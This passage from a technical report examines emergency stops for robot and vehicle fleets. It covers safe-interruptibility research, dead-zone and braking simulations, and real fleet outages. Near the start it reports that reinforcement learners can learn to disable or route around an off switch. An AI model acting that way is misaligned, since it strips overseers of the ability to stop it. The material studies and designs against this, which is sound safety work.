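The last row comes from *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey which reports that such methods can learn to disable an off switch. They try variations of a complete behaviour and keep those that score well. If being stopped would lower the score, a variation that prevents it has an advantage.

For the proofs to hold, the learner has to try every action in every situation again and again, and constant interruptions would prevent this. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the robot ignore some presses of the button early in training. Under one schedule for which they prove the result, the robot obeys a press at step $t$ with probability $1 - c/\log t$, where $c$ is a constant no greater than 1. With $c = 1$, the button would fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller $c$ makes the button more reliable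 but slows exploration. ISO's rules require an emergency stop to be available at all times, so one could not work this way.

How the program records an interruption matters too. In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) trained a Q-learning program in a simple grid world where a simulated person sometimes pressed a button that moved the program away from its task. When interrupted during training, the program learned to walk to the button and disable it. This need not contradict Orseau and Armstrong, because Q-learning will count the lost reward if the program treats its removal as an event in the world rather than as a forced action of its own.

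Riedl and Harrison propose a button that switches the program's sensors and motor commands to a simulation of its surroundings. The program keeps earning simulated reward while an operator moves the real robot to safety. In the grid world, the program no longer learned to disable the button, and its total reward of 9,967 points matched that of a program without interruptions. A real workplace is much harder to simulate convincingly, and they don't guarantee that the method works if the program can inspect and change its own code.

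A simpler precaution is to stop the learning before the robot starts work. When Riedl and Harrison introduced interruptions only after training, the program lost reward but never disabled the button. The problem could return if engineers trained the next version on records of those interruptions.

### When interrupting one robot teaches the others

In a fleet, a robot can also learn from stops that happen to its neighbours. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show the danger with two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Both cars learn from experience, earning reward for arriving quickly and losing some for driving too close to the car in front.

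Adam is in the front car and often takes over to brake, which slows both cars down. Bob, in the car behind, never intervenes. When Bob's car is very close, Adam does not brake because he is afraid of a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, since it loses less from the small penalty for doing so than from the delays. Then it snows, and Adam needs to slow down but is afraid to, even though his brake works and his own car has not disabled anything.

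Giving each car a safely interruptible program does not solve this, because the proofs for a single learner assume that its surroundings follow fixed rules, whereas each car's surroundings include another learner whose behaviour keeps changing. El Mhamdi and colleagues set two conditions for the whole group. Interruptions must not prevent the robots from trying every action repeatedly in every situation, and what a robot learns from a given situation and action must not depend on how often people interrupt the fleet.

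Q-learning meets both conditions if every robot can observe the actions of all the others and people interrupt rarely enough for it to explore. It fails if each robot sees only its own actions. Suppose robots A and B earn a point when they choose the same aisle, and B, when left alone, chooses aisle 1 10% of the time. A then earns a point on 10% of its visits to aisle 1. If an operator sends B to aisle 2 nine times out of ten, A's success rate in aisle 1 falls to 1%. A cannot tell that an operator caused the change, so it learns that aisle 1 is a poor choice.

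El Mhamdi and colleagues propose sending each robot a signal after every step to indicate whether anyone has interrupted any member of the group. If someone has, none of the robots learn from that step. The researchers prove that this restores the property for robots that see only their own actions.

Discarding every step in which any robot was interrupted could waste most of a large fleet's data. If 1,000 robots are each interrupted independently in one step out of 1,000, only about 37% of steps are free of interruptions ($0.999^{1000}$). News of an interruption must also reach every robot, and a broken connection would make some of them learn from steps they should have discarded. The proofs cover programs that store their estimates in a table, and El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks, which most modern systems use, to later work.

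### Keeping the stop outside the program

All these methods depend on some part of the learning program or its data being correct, and an emergency may begin with a fault in that part. The stop should therefore not depend on the program it stops. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers can check rigorously and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. A robot's independent watchdog and spring-applied brakes already follow this principle, as does a data centre operator's ability to end an AI model's process from outside.

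Carey's detour around the shutdown instruction shows why an override is not enough if the program can avoid it. The program should be unable to change the stop circuit, and its training should not reward it for avoiding the button. Safely interruptible learning is a useful addition to the independent stop.

A permission signal also removes much of the incentive to obstruct the stop. The warehouse robot gains working time if it pushes a pallet in front of a stop button. But if the pallet blocks the signal the robot needs in order to move, the robot stops and loses reward, so its program learns to keep the signal's path clear.

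An independent brake on Adam's car would not solve his problem, because he would be just as afraid to use it with Bob following closely. The brake would have to slow Bob's car at the same moment. For cars that learn from each other, the stop may therefore need to cover more than the car in danger.

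## Simulations and robot trials of full and partial stops

If a stop has to cover more than the machine in danger, designers need to know how much more. Researchers can rerun an incident in simulation to see how a different stop would have worked. Real incidents seldom help with this because they can't be repeated.

In *No Need to Stop the Fleet*, Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen (2026) simulated warehouse robots that encounter a local problem, such as a fallen object or a broken robot. They compared a full stop with a **dead zone**, a rectangle of floor around the problem that the controller closes off while the other robots keep working. Any robot already inside has to stay there, because the cause of the problem may be unknown and the robot itself may be out of control.

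Some robots outside the zone will have routes that cross it. Ogorelysheva and colleagues tried two ways of handling them:

- **Basic isolation.** The robot follows its route into the zone and stops there. The controller plans later routes around the zone.
- **Detour.** The robot drives to the edge of the zone, goes around it counterclockwise, and rejoins its old route on the far side.

Basic isolation is simple, but it sends working robots towards the problem, which is dangerous if a person has collapsed there. The safety guarantee also doesn't cover collisions inside the zone. If the zone is a single grid cell, a second robot that arrives will hit the first because it has no free space to stop in.

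### The spacing rule

A detour can make a robot late, or early if it cuts off a corner. The robot may then meet another robot that the original plan kept out of its way. Ogorelysheva and colleagues prevent this by keeping the robots far apart from the start.

Let $P$ be the number of cells in the ring around the zone. For a zone of $w$ by $h$ cells, $P = 2(w+h)+4$, so a single cell has a ring of 8. The proof has three steps.

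1. A robot on a detour is never more than $P$ cells from where the plan would have put it at that moment. If a detour would make a robot more than $P$ steps late or early, the robot enters the zone and stops instead.
2. Two robots on detours can therefore reduce the distance between them by at most $2P$ cells.
3. If the plan always keeps robots at least $2P+1$ cells apart, at least one cell remains between their positions, so they cannot occupy the same cell. A similar argument about arrival times shows that they cannot collide by swapping cells.

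The required spacing is 17 cells for a one-cell zone and 33 for a three-by-three zone. For a five-by-five zone it would be 49, almost the full width of the 50-by-50 grid in the main simulation. Because nobody knows where a problem will occur, the robots must keep this distance everywhere, even when nothing goes wrong.

### What each response cost

Ogorelysheva and colleagues ran each setting 30 times with random jobs, for 1,000 steps each time. In each run, the controller announced one dead zone between steps 166 and 333, always on the route of at least one robot. They also tried two detours with shorter spacings that the proof does not cover. The table gives the approximate number of jobs that 15 robots finished.

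| Response | Jobs finished, one-cell zone | Jobs finished, three-by-three zone |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 50 | 50 |
| Basic isolation | 210 | 210 |
| Detour, proven spacing of $2P+1$ | 74 | 38 |
| Detour, spacing of $P+1$ | 120 | 75 |
| Detour, spacing of $P/2$ | 160 | 125 |

The full stop does badly partly because the robots never restart. They halt about a quarter of the way through the run and stay still for the remaining 750 steps or so, whereas a real warehouse would restart once staff had dealt with the problem.

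This hardly affects the comparison with basic isolation, because the dead zone never reopens either. Basic isolation lost 10 to 16 jobs, usually because one or two robots were stuck in the zone, while the full stop lost about 175. If both responses lasted equally long, isolation would still lose less than a tenth as many jobs. A full stop would be better only if it let staff fix the problem more than ten times as fast, for instance because they could walk straight to it with no robots moving.

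The assumption that the full stop never ends affects the comparison with the proven detour much more. Without any incident, 15 robots would finish about 225 jobs, so the wide spacing reduces output by about 150 jobs even if no dead zone appears. A full stop would have to last about 670 of the 1,000 steps to lose as many. With the larger zone, the proven detour finished only 38 jobs, fewer than the full stop, although Ogorelysheva and colleagues call the full stop the worst performer on every measure.

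With 25 robots and a one-cell zone, the shortest spacing led to collisions in one of 30 runs (3%). This shows that the spacing is unsafe, but one run is too few to estimate how often collisions would happen. The middle spacing led to no collisions, but if it caused them in 10% of runs, there would still be about a 4% chance of seeing none in 30 runs.

The simulated robots also react without delay. On a real floor with one-metre cells, a robot moving at 2 m/s would cross two cells during a one-second delay, so it could not avoid a zone within that distance. The model leaves out people, forklifts, simultaneous incidents and robots that send false reports. A false report would close only a few cells, but if those cells were the only way out of a loading bay, the effect could be almost as bad as closing the whole building.

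Finally, a dead zone works only if the danger has a location, which a software fault shared by every robot does not.

### Braking without a collision

In the dead-zone simulation, a full stop halts every robot instantly. Real robots need room to brake. Ogorelysheva and colleagues cite earlier research in which fleet-wide emergency stops caused further collisions. *Priority-based coordination of mobile robots* (Gregoire, 2014) develops a method that lets robots at an intersection brake at any time without hitting each other. *Robust multirobot coordination using priority encoded homotopic constraints* (2013) gives the proof.

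Each robot follows a fixed path, and wherever two paths cross, a fixed priority determines which robot goes first. The priorities must not form a loop, such as A before B, B before C and C before A. The fleet is **brake-safe** at a given moment if every robot could then brake as hard as possible without causing a collision or changing the order.

At the start of each short time slot, a robot calculates a worst case in which it accelerates for one more slot and then brakes, while the robots with priority over it brake immediately. If it would still stay clear of them, it may accelerate. Otherwise it must brake.

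Suppose robot B is approaching a crossing that robot A has not yet cleared. B is moving at its top speed of 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s², so it needs 2 metres to stop. If a slot lasts half a second, B would travel another metre before braking, so it may keep its speed only if it is more than 3 metres from the crossing.

Let $g_i(s)$ be the highest acceleration that this rule allows robot $i$ when the fleet is in state $s$, and let $u_i$ be the acceleration it actually uses. The proof shows that a fleet which starts brake-safe remains so, without collisions, as long as

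$$u_i \le g_i(s)$$

for every robot in every slot. Full braking is the lowest value $u_i$ can take, so it always satisfies this condition. One robot can therefore brake unexpectedly, or all of them can brake at once, for as long as necessary. Once they return to the rule, every robot eventually gets through the intersection.

In simulations of three robots on crossing paths, either one robot or all three braked for up to 20 slots, and the order never changed. In another simulation, one of eight robots braked unexpectedly. An earlier version of the work, *Priority-based intersection management with kinodynamic constraints* (2013), found that avoiding other robots added less than 15% to travel times when traffic density was 10% on each path. This delay is modest compared with the wide spacing for detours, though the two simulations measured different things.

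The proof assumes that robots follow their paths perfectly and that their brakes work. Gregoire also extends the method to limited errors in sensing and control, but some emergencies exceed those limits. If robot A hits a steel rack, it stops faster than its brakes could manage, and a robot behind it may not have left enough room to stop. A robot whose brakes have jammed open cannot follow the rule.

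### Restarting one robot out of 96

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a trial in which 96 physical two-armed robots practised packing phones into boxes for most of a day. Cloud servers received the robots' camera images, sent back movement commands, and used the results to improve a program that all the robots shared.

At 11:24, robot 20 lost the link to a motion sensor in its base. The control system restarted the robot's software in place, which took 11 minutes, and the robot was working again by 11:37. The rest of the fleet kept working throughout.

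When one unit restarts while the others keep running, it may receive a movement that a server calculated just before the fault, when the arm was in a different position. The system therefore gives each restarted process a new identity, and the process discards any movement addressed to its predecessor. The system also terminates any process that stops responding, much as Isis forces a suspected computer to crash.

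The fleet lost 8.3 of its 660 robot-hours that day, or 1.3%, to 30 faults on 22 robots. In the ten minutes after a fault, the fleet completed a median of 99% as many packing attempts as in the ten minutes before it, and never less than 88% as many.

The researchers did not try stopping all the robots after each fault. They estimated the effect by replaying the day's recorded timings with a full restart added. Some faults began almost together, so the 30 faults formed 19 separate events, one about every 22 minutes. If a full restart takes $r$ minutes and the fleet works for an average of $T$ minutes between events, the share of time it can work is

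$$\frac{T}{T+r}.$$

With ten times as many robots and the same fault rate per robot, $T$ would fall to about 2.2 minutes.

| Length of a full restart | Working time by the formula, 96 robots | Packing attempts kept in the replay, 96 robots | Working time by the formula, 960 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 92% | 92% | 52% |
| 5 minutes | 81% | 86% | 30% |
| 10 minutes | 69% | 74% | 18% |

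Stopping every robot for any fault therefore becomes less practical as a fleet grows. If robots restart individually, the expected share of lost time stays the same regardless of fleet size.

The conditions in this trial favoured individual restarts. The robots worked at their own stations, so one that froze did not block the others, and human operators monitored their safety. Most of the faults had local causes. In one exception, a computer ran out of memory and four robots stopped within two minutes of each other and did not return that day. A faulty update to the shared program would be worse, because restarting the robots one at a time would only reload the fault.

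### Detecting a neighbour's failure

The 96 robots depended on a central system to detect their faults. Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo (2009) studied a method that needs no such system. They based it on fireflies that flash in unison. Each robot flashes a light and adjusts its timing to match its neighbours, so one that stays dark stands out.

*Fault Detection in Autonomous Robots* describes the same method, in which the other robots always treat missing flashes as a sign of a fault. The fault may have disabled the robot's lights or program, or the robot's own self-test may have found a fault and switched off the flashing. The other robots can therefore be warned when a robot stops flashing, even if it can no longer send a message.

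The researchers tested the method on real robots and in simulation. A figure in a thesis by Millard shows ten small robots, called s-bots, flashing in synchrony. The IRIDIA laboratory's project page, *From Fireflies to Fault Tolerant Swarms of Robots*, reports that the robots detected failed neighbours correctly and "in a timely manner", and that a group with simulated self-repair could survive fairly high failure rates.

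How quickly the robots need to detect a missing flash depends on what they do next. If they flash every five seconds, a neighbour may take that long to notice one missing flash, and a robot moving at 2 m/s covers ten metres in that time. Waiting for a second missing flash would reduce false alarms but double the distance. A robot hidden behind a shelf would also appear dark. This false alarm matters little if a neighbour only goes to look, but it would be a poor reason to stop the whole fleet without a second report.

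Other methods detect subtler faults but may take longer. CORDIS's *Novel fault-detection technology for environmental monitoring by robot teams*, a summary of EU-funded research, describes an algorithm that learns to distinguish normal from abnormal behaviour while the robots work. The algorithm detected faults within three minutes in more than 90% of tested cases. This may be quick enough for robots that measure water quality, but a warehouse robot could travel 360 metres in that time.

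A group of robots can sometimes stop relying on a faulty source of information without stopping any robot. In *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*, the robots set up backup communication paths before a fault occurs. They then compare the information that arrives by different paths and use a statistical test to decide whether a discrepancy is a fault. If it is, they route messages around the fault until it clears. In tests with faulty position data, the robots still moved into the intended formation, and the method raised few false alarms.

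### Training a group to react together

*Collective Conditioned Reflex* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which predates the work on dead zones, describes an attempt to train robots to avoid a danger that only some of them had encountered. The idea came from schools of fish, in which the fish nearest a predator turn first and the others follow.

Each simulated robot predicts where its last command should have taken it and compares this with where it ended up. The squared difference is its emergency score, which it sends to the robots within radio range. During training, a robot gets extra reward for moving away from others with higher scores, so it can learn to avoid a hidden obstacle it has never detected. In one example, the first two robots ran into the obstacle and the rest steered around it.

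He and colleagues tested this with three learning methods and three dangers: a hidden obstacle, turbulence and strong wind. On average, it reduced the share of time robots spent in danger by 42%, although one method did worse than before in strong wind. The robots also became more cautious. In turbulence, which they could have crossed, the share that reached their destination fell from about 97% to 74%.

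These results come from a simple two-dimensional simulation, and training gives no guarantee like the braking proof's. The score also does not distinguish a dangerous place from a damaged robot. A robot with a jammed wheel would miss its predicted position too, so its neighbours might learn to avoid it even if its surroundings were safe.

### How much testing would be enough

Simulation is useful for comparing responses to the same event and exposing bad rules, as it did with the shortest detour spacing. It is much weaker as evidence that a dangerous failure is rare. Performance level d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, engineers would need about three million hours without such a failure. The 96 robots worked a combined 660 hours in their day of packing phones, so they would have to repeat that work every day for more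 than 12 years.

A computer could simulate three million hours much faster, but only with the faults its programmers had thought to include. A programmer might well include flat batteries and lost sensor links, yet overlook the shared memory problem that stopped four robots together. Engineers can make the simulation more realistic by basing it on braking distances, message delays and lost signals measured at the real site. They can also cause faults deliberately, such as by switching off a robot's radio while it is moving. For faults that nobody has anticipated, the best evidence comes from fleets already in service, including driverless cars that have stopped in city streets.

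## What happened when whole fleets stopped by fault

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the internet company Baidu, began to stop in traffic across Wuhan, in central China. The police received the first calls about blocked roads at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer later put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

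Apollo Go has more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan, according to Singh in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. The fault therefore stopped perhaps a tenth of the local fleet, or a larger share of the cars on the road that evening. Apollo Go deliberately stopped the others the next day by suspending its service throughout the city.

### In the middle lane

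The cars stopped in traffic instead of pulling over. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes them standing at intersections and in the middle lanes of ring roads with their hazard lights blinking. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) reports that some had stopped in the fast lane.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes the account of Lu Guanggu, a passenger whose car halted on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The app continued to show his trip as active, and customer service didn't answer. After about 30 minutes, a recorded voice in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of the passing traffic. His journey, normally 20 minutes, took nearly two hours.

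Lu also said that the car left the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system responded. If he is right, the car could still steer and drive, and it had stopped because it lacked an instruction or permission.

Other passengers had mixed luck with the same button. One reached an agent within seconds, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). For another, the system repeatedly cut off his SOS calls, and he phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that passing traffic police rescued a third passenger, but Apollo Go still charged the full fare. A support line staffed for scattered breakdowns is likely to fail when 100 cars break down at once.

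The police said nobody was injured, according to Reuters, but there were collisions. Wang mentions videos of cars that other vehicles had hit from behind, and 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary written 100 days later, reports several such accidents.

### Two explanations

The police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", a term that covers many possible causes. FintecDaily cites an unnamed industry source who thought the cars had met an unexpected condition and triggered a built-in safety check, which would make the stop an intended protective response. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) cites unnamed analysts who suspect that a cloud communication fault or a software flaw activated a "safe stop".

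Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, similarly told Jiemian News that a broken link between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a failure of the driving software. The commentary by 数智研究社 presents the broken link as fact but cites no source.

The police and the unnamed sources could both be right. A server may have failed, and each car may then have run a dormant process that stops it when it loses contact. The "network issue" message fits this explanation. The number of cars fits less well, because a complete loss of connection should have stopped every Apollo Go car in the city, but a fault in one group of servers might have stopped only 100.

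On 2 April an official of Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish the findings of an investigation. By late July neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). FintecDaily found that, as of 5 September, Baidu still had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

### Four months to restart

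Later in April, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for autonomous vehicles. Companies could not add cars, start pilot projects or enter new cities. Reuters could not verify the report, which relied on unnamed sources. Two competitors, Pony.ai and WeRide, said that their existing services were running normally.

In July The Straits Times carried a second Bloomberg report, again based on unnamed sources, that some cities were issuing permits after an industry-wide review ended in late June. The company Momenta had by then announced a permit for trials in Shenzhen, which gave the report some outside support.

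The freeze stopped fleets from growing but let them keep driving. Under the shared-fault rule, this is reasonable for Baidu's competitors, because they use different software and are less likely to have the same fault. It is harder to judge for Baidu's own cars outside Wuhan. FintecDaily reports that Apollo Go operates in about 20 Chinese cities, but the suspension it describes covered only Wuhan. If cars in the other cities depended on the same servers or stopping rule, they could have failed in the same way.

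In early August, passengers could again hail cars in three Wuhan districts, 凤凰网科技 reported. FintecDaily describes this as a cautious, partial return limited to outlying areas with simpler roads. Passengers in one district completed trips, but those in another waited a long time without getting a car.

The suspension took away far more working time than the fault did. If 100 cars each stood in the road for two hours, the fault took away 200 car-hours. If the suspension then idled 500 cars that would each have worked ten hours a day for 120 days, it took away 600,000 car-hours, or 3,000 times as many. The suspension may still have been right, because nobody outside the investigation knew whether the fault would recur. But a fleet owner who wants to reduce the time lost to a stop would gain most from being able to find the cause quickly and prove that it is gone.

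### San Francisco and the queue for human help

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 put out traffic lights across much of the city. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, which Alphabet owns, stalled at junctions and held up traffic.

Waymo explained the cause within days. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm its reading of the junction before it proceeds. The power cut caused a spike in these requests, which created a backlog and left cars waiting in the road for answers.

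A simple model shows how a fleet of working cars can come to a halt this way. Let $n$ be the number of cars, $\lambda$ the number of requests each makes per hour of driving, $c$ the number of remote workers and $\mu$ the number of requests each worker can answer in an hour. If the cars send more requests than the workers can answer, a queue grows. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue levels off when the cars still driving produce exactly as many as the workers can handle:

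$$(n-W)\,\lambda = c\,\mu, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W = n - \frac{c\,\mu}{\lambda},$$

where $W$ is the number of cars waiting.

Suppose there are 1,000 cars and ten workers who can each answer 120 requests an hour, or 1,200 in total. (These numbers are invented, not Waymo's.) On an ordinary day each car asks for help once every two hours, for a total of 500 requests an hour, and hardly anyone waits. In a power cut each moving car asks three times an hour. Then $W = 1{,}000 - 1{,}200/3 = 600$, so 600 cars are stopped at any moment, and each waits half an hour on average.

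| Requests per car per hour | Cars waiting, 10 workers | Cars waiting, 20 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 1.5 | 200 | Almost none |
| 3 | 600 | 200 |
| 6 | 800 | 600 |

In this model, each car takes a sensible precaution by asking for confirmation at a failed traffic light, but when hundreds of lights fail, these requests cause the stoppage. Halving the number of requests helps exactly as much as doubling the staff and is probably easier during an emergency.

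Waymo suspended the service that evening and restored it the next day. It chose to reduce the requests, announcing that it would send its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. The risk is that a car that sends fewer requests will sometimes proceed when a person would have told it to wait.

### Cruise and the car that pulled over

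In Wuhan and in San Francisco, many cars stopped at almost the same time. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, grounded all its driverless cars in October 2023 because of what one of them had done.

On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the accident as a side impact, so the car started to pull over, its usual response, with the woman underneath. It dragged her 20 feet (about six metres), according to Gioino (2026) in *“萝卜快跑”大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放*. She survived with serious injuries.

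Pulling over was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, and Zhu wanted the cars in Wuhan to do the same. A car should avoid stopping dead in a fast lane, but it should do so if a person is under its wheels. It therefore has to detect which situation it is in, possibly with sensors that the collision has just damaged. A designer can reduce the danger by having the car stay where it is after any impact it cannot classify, but on a motorway this would leave it exposed to the traffic behind.

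Cruise's case is the best historical argument for treating one unit's failure as evidence about all the others. The fault was in software that every car ran, so $q$ in the shared-fault rule was close to 1. Inspecting the other cars would have found nothing unusual, because the program was written to produce the faulty response.

The stop nevertheless took more than three weeks. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise halted driverless operation in the rest of the country two days later. The department's main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department had not understood from Cruise at first that the car had dragged the woman. A regulator that has to rely on a company's report about its own car is in much the same position as a controller that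 has to rely on a damaged robot's self-test.

In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software. It estimated that, without the change, a similar accident with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet that drove a million miles a month would have one every 10 to 100 months. On this estimate, keeping the cars running for three more weeks added between 0.007 and 0.07 expected accidents.

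That small number is not good evidence that grounding the fleet was excessive, because Cruise made the estimate after engineers had found the fault. On the morning after the accident, nobody could say whether the car had mishandled a freak event or whether its software misread collisions in general. A temporary stop is most useful during that period of uncertainty, but this one began when the period was mostly over.

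Cruise went back on the road in 2024 with human safety drivers. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work that December, before the driverless service had returned.

### Rules for stalled cars

Regulators have begun to specify what a car must do when it loses help, and how soon somebody must come for it.

China's first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers cars that need a driver ready to take over and cars that need no driver within a set area. According to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026), the standard requires these cars to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver, and specifies when a car must begin a minimal-risk response and how it must carry it out. A Baidu subsidiary helped draft the standard.

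央视新闻's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026) reports that the ministry in charge had started the project in 2025, so the standard was not simply a reaction to Wuhan. But one provision in the June 2026 draft is directly relevant to what may have happened there. According to 数智研究社, the draft required a car to handle the situation with its own onboard system when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. TechNode lists remote assistance among the subjects of the final text. If the final wording is as strict, a manufacturer will not be able to excuse a stop in the fast lane by blaming a lost connection.

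Shanghai has gone further on recovery. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) summarises the city's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, which apply from 30 October 2026. When a driverless vehicle cannot move, its operator must send staff to it within 15 minutes. There must normally be one remote safety officer per vehicle, though the authorities can approve one for every three. The operator must also suspend operation at once after certain serious crashes. (The guide's compiler used language models to prepare it and warns that it is not authoritative.)

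The staffing rule would have helped in a stoppage like San Francisco's. With one officer for three cars, no car would have waited behind more than two others. The 15-minute rule is harder to meet in a mass failure. If clearing a car takes a crew half an hour including travel, ten crews need five hours to clear 100 cars, and 50 crews need one hour. An operator that plans for separate breakdowns has no reason to keep 50 crews ready, so meeting the rule requires either a reserve shared with the police or cars that can clear the road by themselves.

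A revision of China's national road traffic law would also let the authorities order a manufacturer to suspend an automated-driving system that poses a risk to road safety. This would give regulators explicit power to stop a whole fleet. The guide lists the revision as a draft that the legislature published for comment in August 2026.

Under AB 1777, a 2024 California law, emergency officials can send the operator of a driverless fleet an electronic message marking an area, starting from 1 July 2026. The operator then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area. The law also requires a two-way voice link in each car so that firefighters and police can speak to the operator. Both measures are useful in a fire or when a water main bursts, but they do little for a car that has stopped because it cannot reach its operator, since the instruction to leave would have to travel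 over the same broken link.

### CrowdStrike and the computers that could not restart

The largest of these stoppages affected computers rather than vehicles. CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes a program that monitors Windows computers for attacks. Dormant processes do much of the program's work, acting when they detect something suspicious. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a small file with new descriptions of what to look for, and about 8.5 million computers crashed.

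CrowdStrike traced the fault to a new file that referred to 21 inputs when the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the twenty-first, it accessed memory it was not allowed to use. This kind of error crashes only the program itself if it is an ordinary one, but CrowdStrike's ran in the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer.

Many of the computers kept crashing when restarted, because the program loaded early in start-up and read the same file again.

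CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, and computers that were switched off or disconnected during that time never received it. Withdrawing the file did not fix most of the others, which kept crashing before they could download a correction. A technician had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the file, and a computer with an encrypted disk also needed its recovery key. If this took 15 minutes per machine, 8.5 million machines would need about 2.1 million hours of work. Some recovered after repeated restarts, and CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of its affected installations were working again within a week. Meanwhile, airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

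Microsoft estimated that the crash had hit less than 1% of all Windows computers. The damage was disproportionate because so many of the affected computers belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals, where other work depended on them. Similarly, stopping 100 taxis on ring roads causes more disruption than stopping 100 in a car park.

CrowdStrike afterwards added a check on the number of inputs and began to release such files in stages. Staged release is a simple way to limit the damage from a shared fault in an update. If the company had sent the file to 1% of computers and waited an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. With security software, however, the delay leaves the other 99% without protection against a new attack for that hour.

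### The cases compared

| | Wuhan, 2026 | San Francisco, 2025 | Cruise, 2023 | CrowdStrike, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | "System failure", perhaps a lost link | Power cut, then a backlog of requests | One collision, then decisions by regulator and company | Faulty update |
| Units stopped | At least 100 by the fault, then the city's whole service | Cars at dark junctions, then the whole service | Every driverless car | About 8.5 million computers |
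| Where they stopped | In traffic lanes, some on ring roads | At junctions | Off the road | In offices, airports and hospitals |
| Harm | Rear-end collisions, trapped passengers, no injuries according to police | Blocked traffic | A serious injury before the stop | Cancelled flights, delayed medical care |
| Recovery | Police and staff on the spot, partial service after four months | Service back the next day | No return to driverless service | Mostly by hand, largely complete in a week |
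| Change afterwards | Industry review, but Baidu has disclosed no technical fix | Fewer requests for confirmation | Car stays put after such a collision | Input check and staged releases |

Cruise was the only one of the four cases in which people stopped the fleet because of what they had learned from one unit. That stop was slow, but it left no car in the middle of a road. In the other three cases, something the units had in common stopped them wherever they were, without anyone deciding to stop them. None of the four cases involved an outsider who wanted the fleet to stop.

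### Accidents that did not happen

Reports of fleet stoppages count the harm that a stop causes but not the harm it prevents. If the Wuhan cars had kept driving without their link, some might have met a situation that needed remote help and hit someone, or they might all have reached their destinations. The number of stranded passengers doesn't show which would have happened.

The known cases also overstate how often a mass stop goes badly, because a fleet that loses its connection, pulls over and resumes ten minutes later rarely makes the news. Waymo only disclosed that its cars had crossed 7,000 dark traffic signals because it had to explain why some cars had stalled.

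The absence of injuries in Wuhan does not show that such stops are safe. If each of 100 stopped cars had an independent 3% chance of causing an injury, the chance that nobody was hurt would still be about 5%. At that rate, stopping 1,000 cars in the same way would cause about 30 injuries. The true rate may be far lower, but data from one evening are not enough to establish it.

Better evidence would come from the cars' own recordings. Engineers could take the last minutes before each car stopped, simulate what would have happened if it had driven on, and count the collisions. They could then do the same with the car pulling over. China has had a mandatory standard for recording automated-driving data since January 2026, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, so recordings from Wuhan may well exist.

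## How fleet-wide stops can be abused

Nobody stopped the taxis in Wuhan on purpose, as far as anyone has disclosed. But on Poland's railways, unauthorized people deliberately stop trains hundreds of times a year, using an emergency signal that works as designed.

Emergency stops are open to abuse because they have to work for anyone. A worker who sees a colleague's hand in a machine has no time to enter a password. On a lathe the risk is small, because a prankster has to walk up to the machine and can stop only that one. A radio or internet trigger works from a distance, and a fleet-wide trigger stops many machines at once. The damage a stranger can do therefore depends on who can send the stop and how many units respond to it.

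### The Polish radio stop

Polish trains carry a system called Radio-stop. A driver or dispatcher who notices a danger, such as two trains on the same track, sends an alarm by radio, and trains that receive it brake. The older analogue version cannot check who sent the alarm.

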